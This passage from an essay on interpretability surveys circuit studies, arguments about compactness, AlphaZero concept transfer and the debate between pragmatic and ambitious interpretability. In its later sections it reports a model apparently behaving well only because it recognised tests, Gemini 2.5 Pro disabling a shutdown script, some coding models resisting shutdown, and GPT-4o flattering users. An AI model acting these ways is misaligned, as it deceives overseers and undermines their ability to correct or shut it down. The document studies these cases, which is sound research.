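*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same trigonometric addition in a network that generates images of the answers. There is some evidence that language models add this way too. Sutter and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Kantamneni and Tegmark titled *Language models use trigonometry to do addition*. Arora and colleagues found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that matter only for sums ending in a particular digit. This is consistent with trigonometric addition, since a wave that repeats every ten numbers would distinguish the last digits, but we can't tell from those neurons alone how the model combines such waves.

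It is less clear whether larger models have unique explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* could not list the circuits of a large network, but it found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a classifier for handwritten zeros and ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of the kind of neuron group that a demonstration on a language model would report, using models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is mildly encouraging, because the published examples mostly concern questions that the model answers with high confidence.

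Networks that behave identically can also differ inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 small recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. All were trained to determine whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and all were perfectly accurate. The smallest set of units that carried the running answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

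Some of the variety comes from the models and some from the methods. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that Llama 2 7B uses several parallel pathways to write the answer when it reasons step by step. It also explains how two standard tests can disagree. The first corrupts one part while the rest works normally, and the second restores one part while the rest is corrupted. If two parts are both needed, corrupting either one spoils the answer, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either part is enough by itself, corrupting one does nothing, but restoring one repairs the answer. A researcher who uses only one test will miss parts of some circuits.

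Such choices matter most when a circuit serves as evidence. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in a circuit analysis and traced their effects through to the statement someone might file with a regulator. The resulting circuits differed in function, so they were not just different descriptions of one mechanism. Requiring the smallest possible circuit would remove some of this freedom, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that finding it is computationally intractable. Without that requirement, anyone can produce another valid circuit by adding a part that has no effect.

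Scale is a separate obstacle. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain a 512-neuron network that did one task, and they expected larger models to use bigger and more numerous circuits for harder tasks. They could also check their explanation on every possible input, which is impossible for a language model. Explanations of larger models will have to rely on samples or on proofs like those of Gross and colleagues, whose guarantees were already loose for a network with a single attention head.

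## Go and chess networks described by their training and their concepts

The network that adds modulo 113 has a short explanation partly because addition has one. There is no known short explanation of how to play Go well, though neural networks now play this board game, in which players take turns placing stones to surround territory, better than any person. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) concluded from cases like this that researchers should study how networks learn instead of trying to explain the trained network. Kording had earlier helped show that the standard methods of neuroscience reveal little about a microprocessor.

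### The argument from compactness

A programmer can write fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can be taught to understand those lines. Training then sets millions of weights. Anyone can look up every weight and rerun every calculation, but according to Lillicrap and Kording, nobody can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog, or why a Go network prefers one move to another, except by pointing to the weights.

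Lillicrap and Kording think the difference is size. A person can grasp a description that fits on a few pages and use it to build variations. They consider compactness necessary, at least so far, for any meaningful understanding. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games but a compact description, since a player who follows three rules in order of importance will never lose. Nobody knows such a list for Go. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably likely games at about 10^1600, assuming 800 moves with 100 options each. Even after a thousand facts that each ruled out half of the remaining games, about 10^1299 would be left. They also think that however many rules of good play someone writes down, the ones left out will still matter a good deal. People who write Go manuals have long tried to distil the game, mostly without success.

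A network that plays Go very well therefore has to reflect this complexity, and any description short enough to read would describe a worse player. The same goes for recognising objects. Nobody could work out from general principles that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that clowns often hold them. When researchers compress image classifiers into smaller networks, they can't readily get below about 100,000 parameters, which is still far too many to read.

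The instructions for making a network fit on a few pages. They specify the architecture, the training objective, the learning rule and, for Go, a procedure for searching ahead through possible moves. The training data would not fit, but the instructions only need to include a source for it. Someone with the instructions can change them to make a different network, while the weights alone are useful only for the task the network already does.

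Physicists can predict how a gas will behave from its temperature and pressure, without knowing what every atom is doing. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone will find such variables for the brain's harder tasks. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. But Lillicrap and Kording don't rule out an intermediate language for describing trained networks. Their test is whether it would let a programmer write a strong Go network directly, without training. They also say that people may never understand such networks, though more intelligent machines might.

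### Is compactness what matters?

The number of possible games is a poor guide to whether good play has a short description. In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With large heaps the number of possible games is astronomical, but the rule for good play is always to leave heap sizes that, written in binary, have an even number of 1s in every column. The case against a short description of good play in Go therefore rests on people's failure to find one. Centuries of failed attempts are evidence, but strong networks have played good moves that experts had not considered.

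A short description can also be useless. A program would play perfect Go if it tried every sequence of moves to the end of the game, then chose the move that does best against the strongest replies. This description takes one sentence, but no computer could finish the calculation. The program is simulable in Lipton's sense based on a model's size, but not in his sense based on the length of a single computation.

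Lillicrap and Kording thought that most of the incompressible information in a network comes from the world. But AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games, used no human games and produced its own training data by playing against itself. In principle, then, a few pages of code and the random numbers used in training determine all its weights. By this measure the trained network is extremely compressible, although knowing this doesn't help anyone understand its moves. Lillicrap and Kording's argument therefore works better for image classifiers than for self-taught Go programs.

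Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, illustrate the general point with a zip file, which is shorter than the original file but not obviously easier to understand. They regard explanations as a kind of compression that helps people understand. They want an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs, since different algorithms can give the same answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explicitly assume that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, which Lillicrap and Kording doubt. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that explaining networks through their internal workings can't succeed unless it is true.

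Small networks can be hard to understand too. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on algorithmic tasks. The center offers them as difficult test cases for attempts to explain networks completely. The largest network's weights would fit on a few pages, so all the networks would count as compact if only length mattered.

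Compactness is therefore not sufficient for understanding, and whether it is necessary depends on what has to be compact. Engineers don't keep a complete description of a microprocessor in mind. They know how the main blocks fit together and look up the details of whichever block they need, so each piece of the description is short even though the whole is long. This works because designers keep a chip's parts separate. Training doesn't keep a network's parts separate, so a short account of one part may fail when another becomes active. The premise that understanding requires compactness is more plausible for trained networks than for machines in general, but even there it applies mainly to complete understanding, since a short description could still cover much of what a network does.

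### What the recipe leaves out

A training recipe can explain why a Go network is strong and what to change to make a stronger one. It helps much less in deciding whether to trust a particular network, because the same recipe can produce networks that behave differently. For example, the 200 identically designed image classifiers that Morcos and colleagues trained differed in how well they tolerated the removal of neurons, and the 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained to add modulo 59 didn't all organise their neurons in the same way.

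There is less evidence from games. A 2025 study of AlphaZero's chess, by a team that included several DeepMind researchers, compared two versions of the program that were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of playing strength. With that gap, the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one. The two versions disagreed about the best move in some positions. The team made this comparison to find knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late in training, so the disagreement shows how behaviour changes during training, not how it varies between separate runs.

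KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, shows that a good description of a network's function can miss something important. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that made KataGo stronger than any person, even though human amateurs could beat the opponent. It won mainly by getting KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late to save the stones. People have since learned to use this trick, which also works against other strong Go programs.

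"Plays excellent Go" is a correct description of KataGo and predicts the result of nearly every normal game, but nobody could have predicted from it that KataGo would lose to a weak player who surrounds a ring of its stones. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself, so it had little experience of opponents who would steer the game towards such positions, which helps to explain the weakness in hindsight. Someone who knew this might have expected a blind spot but couldn't have said where. Wang and colleagues found it by training an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, without interpreting any of KataGo's neurons.

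AlphaZero may have similar weaknesses. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) mentions earlier work suggesting that adversarial changes to a position could mislead it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Concepts may be a useful level of description between a network's training recipe and its individual neurons. AlphaZero's chess is a good place to look for them because chess players have a rich vocabulary to compare with what the network has learned. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and patterns inside the network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

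That study looked for concepts people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ones they didn't have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a direction in a layer. To find candidates, they used the program's own choices. Before moving, AlphaZero searches ahead through many possible continuations, prefers one and rejects others. For each pair of a preferred and a rejected continuation, the researchers looked for a vector *v* with as few nonzero weights as possible such that, at each step,

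*v* · (activations on the preferred line) ≥ *v* · (activations on the rejected line)

This captures plans that increase something, such as the activity of White's pieces. Reversing the inequality captures plans that prevent something, such as losing a piece. Either way, a concept has to hold over a sequence of moves, whereas a typical neuron label applies to a single position.

Many of these vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the team filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. A concept passed only if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the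 candidates. The second filter kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games, and removed 27.1% of what remained.

Four grandmasters then took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they tried to find the best continuation in each position. In the second, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's solutions. In the third, they tried new positions for the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. The table gives the puzzles on which their answer matched AlphaZero's.

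| Grandmaster | Before seeing solutions | After seeing solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. The published counts seem to imply a standard error of at least 0.3. That would make the result less certain, but the gain would still be more than twice the error.

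The bigger weakness is that the study had no control condition for the grandmasters. The student networks were compared with networks trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero solutions and then took the same test. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. They think this is less likely for people whose job includes searching for unobvious ideas, and present the study as a proof of concept. Some puzzles may also have been easier than others, although the team assigned them to the phases at random.

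One puzzle from the study shows why AlphaZero's concepts are hard to put into words. The grandmaster played a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. This seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. The sacrifice leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but losing if it is still on h7.

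The researchers say that such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them. They describe another one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would give a player little idea what to do in a new position. After studying four solved examples of the concept in the bishop puzzle, a grandmaster went from none right to two out of four. The examples conveyed something the researchers couldn't put into a short phrase.

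The grandmasters' answers came to match AlphaZero's more often, which is a limited form of simulability, although they were trying to find good moves, not to imitate it. They didn't learn how AlphaZero's layers compute the concept, so they gained no insight into its parts. They still missed more than half of the new puzzles. Lillicrap and Kording would presumably attribute the remaining mistakes to complexity that no short list of rules or concepts can capture.

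### Starting from the top

Some researchers think these difficulties are a reason to study what a network does before studying its parts. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue for this in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They note that meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by counting every neuron's contribution. Large AI models are complex systems too, and their important properties may only appear at a higher level.

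Their central argument is close to Lillicrap and Kording's. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and people would like an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a compression of at least a billion to one. If that were possible, they argue, the model could probably have been far smaller in the first place. They also worry that a short explanation would lose important details, because much of a model's complexity handles unusual cases for which no simple rule works, and these are often the dangerous ones. KataGo's ring is an example, since any summary of its play short enough to be useful would probably have left it out.

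Instead, they recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or weakens them, for example to make a model more honest. On this approach, understanding a model means knowing which high-level properties it represents and being able to detect and change them. They note that models often keep most of their behaviour even when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests to them that a model's organisation matters more than any single component.

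But any short description, including theirs, can lose the unusual cases. A direction labelled "honesty" is a much shorter summary of a model than a map of its circuits, and it could fail in the situations they worry about. Their demand for a single paragraph is also unusually strict, since nobody expects to understand a microprocessor or a human kidney from one. Their argument is strong against the hope for an explanation that is both complete and brief, but weaker against longer explanations that people can consult one part at a time.

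### Understanding as successful prediction

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that over the past year it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, partly because of disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. The change was notable because Nanda had led the work on modular addition, still one of the most complete explanations of a trained network. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes starting from a real problem, choosing a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first.

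In the team's favourite example, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stresses that the method was simple and required little knowledge of the rest of the model. The team acknowledges a possible confounder, that the vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour itself, though they doubt it.

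On this view, someone understands a behaviour if they can make a prediction about it that could turn out wrong but turns out right. The team applied this to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down while it worked through a list of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation. After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers suspected that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. If so, a clearer instruction should fix the problem. They told the model that the shutdown took priority over everything else, and it then complied every time. Another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same change, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

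Neuron labels would probably have been a poor way to settle whether the model was confused or trying to survive, because a neuron labelled "being shut down" could fire in either case. The experiment tested how the model responded to a clearer instruction, where the two explanations imply different behaviour. But a correct prediction about one change to a prompt covers much less than the account of modular addition, which held for every possible input.

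Nanda's team at Google DeepMind thinks partial understanding works because networks have some clear structure that drives most of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Researchers have made progress on the clear structure but little on the rules of thumb. Lillicrap and Kording describe Go similarly, but Nanda's team thinks the clear part may be enough for many purposes. For KataGo, the clear part might include good general strategy and still leave out the ring.

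### The case for complete understanding

Four days after Google DeepMind's post, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had worked on the weight-sparse transformers, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in reply. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program with print statements. Each printed message gives little information, so a wrong guess can survive for a long time, while a debugger often shows at once that several assumptions were wrong. Looking inside the model should matter most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they would if a model were hiding its aims. Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, so a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning.

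Gao's standard for understanding a model requires much more than successful prediction. Researchers would have to be able to replace the model's activations with the values their explanations predict, without making the model perform worse. They would also have to show that a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers currently use weaker ones. Gao takes this to mean that the field can measure its progress for a long time, and suggests that a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, would be a good step.

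A commenter on the post raised the most interesting objection. They think full understanding is unattainable if it means that one person can answer any question about a model, because models take in more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in their head. Even if the person could take as long as they liked over each question and look up only what is relevant, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. If they settle for a good but uncertain answer, it is hard to see how this differs from the pragmatic approach. The commenter still wants the ambitious research to continue, since it may lead to methods that last longer.

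Researchers on both sides accept incomplete explanations for now, so their disagreement is probably about how much to invest in making them more complete. A commenter under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by the results expected within ten years. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Both can be true, but neither helps decide whether neural networks have a Newtonian explanation.

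Yogesh worries more specifically, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, that researchers will treat two goals as one, learning how a model works and improving some measure of its behaviour. If they judge their work only by the second, they will keep methods that beat simple alternatives and drop methods that taught them something without improving a score. Methods that look inside a model also take more resources, so they start at a disadvantage. Google DeepMind can reply that its tasks may be tests of understanding, as in the shutdown case. But a vector that suppresses a behaviour can pass such a test even if nobody knows what else the vector does.

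*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, using only information that passes through a short list of concepts people can inspect. The assistant would need to understand the model thoroughly to do this well, but people would only need to check its answers. This takes up Lillicrap and Kording's suggestion that machines might understand what people can't. It also brings back the problem of labels, because a person reading the list has to know whether the concepts' names fit, and the assistant could predict very well even if they didn't.

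### What interpretability has delivered

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) defends the field against the claim that it is hopeless or pointless. Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on. This is less reassuring given that Jonas and Kording learned little from a microprocessor, which is also deterministic and to which they had complete access. But they were testing particular methods, and Potts takes the failure of current methods as a reason to look for better ones.

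Potts would judge understanding largely by whether it leads to better models. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of a picture a classifier relied on, and used it to build a better classifier. Researchers who studied how transformers track word order found weaknesses in the original method, and their replacements helped models handle much longer texts. Potts counts such studies as interpretability even when nobody traced a circuit, so the field's record looks better than it would under a narrower definition.

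Potts concedes more on safety. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users so much that the company had to correct it. As far as is publicly known, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions, without identifying any responsible weights or activations. To assess a model's risk today, Potts would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest in interpretability for the time when such tests stop being enough. The KataGo result supports this order of priorities, because an opponent trained to win found the flaw, though such a search can miss other flaws.

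### Several levels at once

*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* recommends using Marr's three levels to combine these approaches. It argues against working only from the bottom up partly by using the example of the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped all of its neurons and connections, but the map alone has not been enough to explain how the worm behaves. Working only from the top down is also insufficient, because many algorithms can produce the same behaviour and knowing the physical parts helps to narrow them down.

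The paper uses deception as its example. At the top level, researchers would ask what counts as lying for an AI system, when a model lies, and what function lying serves. At the middle level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and the intention to mislead, and how it combines them when choosing an answer. At the bottom level, they would look for the neurons, layers and attention heads that do this. Most work so far has been at the bottom level, with some in the middle, and the paper argues that the neglected top level is perhaps the most important. Without that work, a "deception neuron" might respond to fiction, sarcasm or discussions of fraud, and researchers would have no definition of deception to check the label against.

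On this approach, understanding a system means having an account of it at each level and showing that the accounts fit together. Kästner and Crook similarly argue that explaining a system piece by piece doesn't reveal how it works as a whole, and that safety requires this knowledge. The three-level approach is the most demanding of these standards apart from Gao's, and the paper accepts that a single study may not be able to cover all three levels. The approach also gives researchers little guidance on what to do when they can't find a tidy algorithm at the middle level.

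That may be the situation with Go. People know the rules and what it means to win at the top level, and they have every weight at the bottom. In between, they understand the search procedure but mostly not how the network guiding it evaluates positions. The ring trick gives them a specific question to start with: how does KataGo's network decide whether a group of stones is safe, and why does it get this wrong when the group forms a loop? An answer would have to name the neurons or directions involved, explain how they combine, and predict which other shapes KataGo will misjudge.
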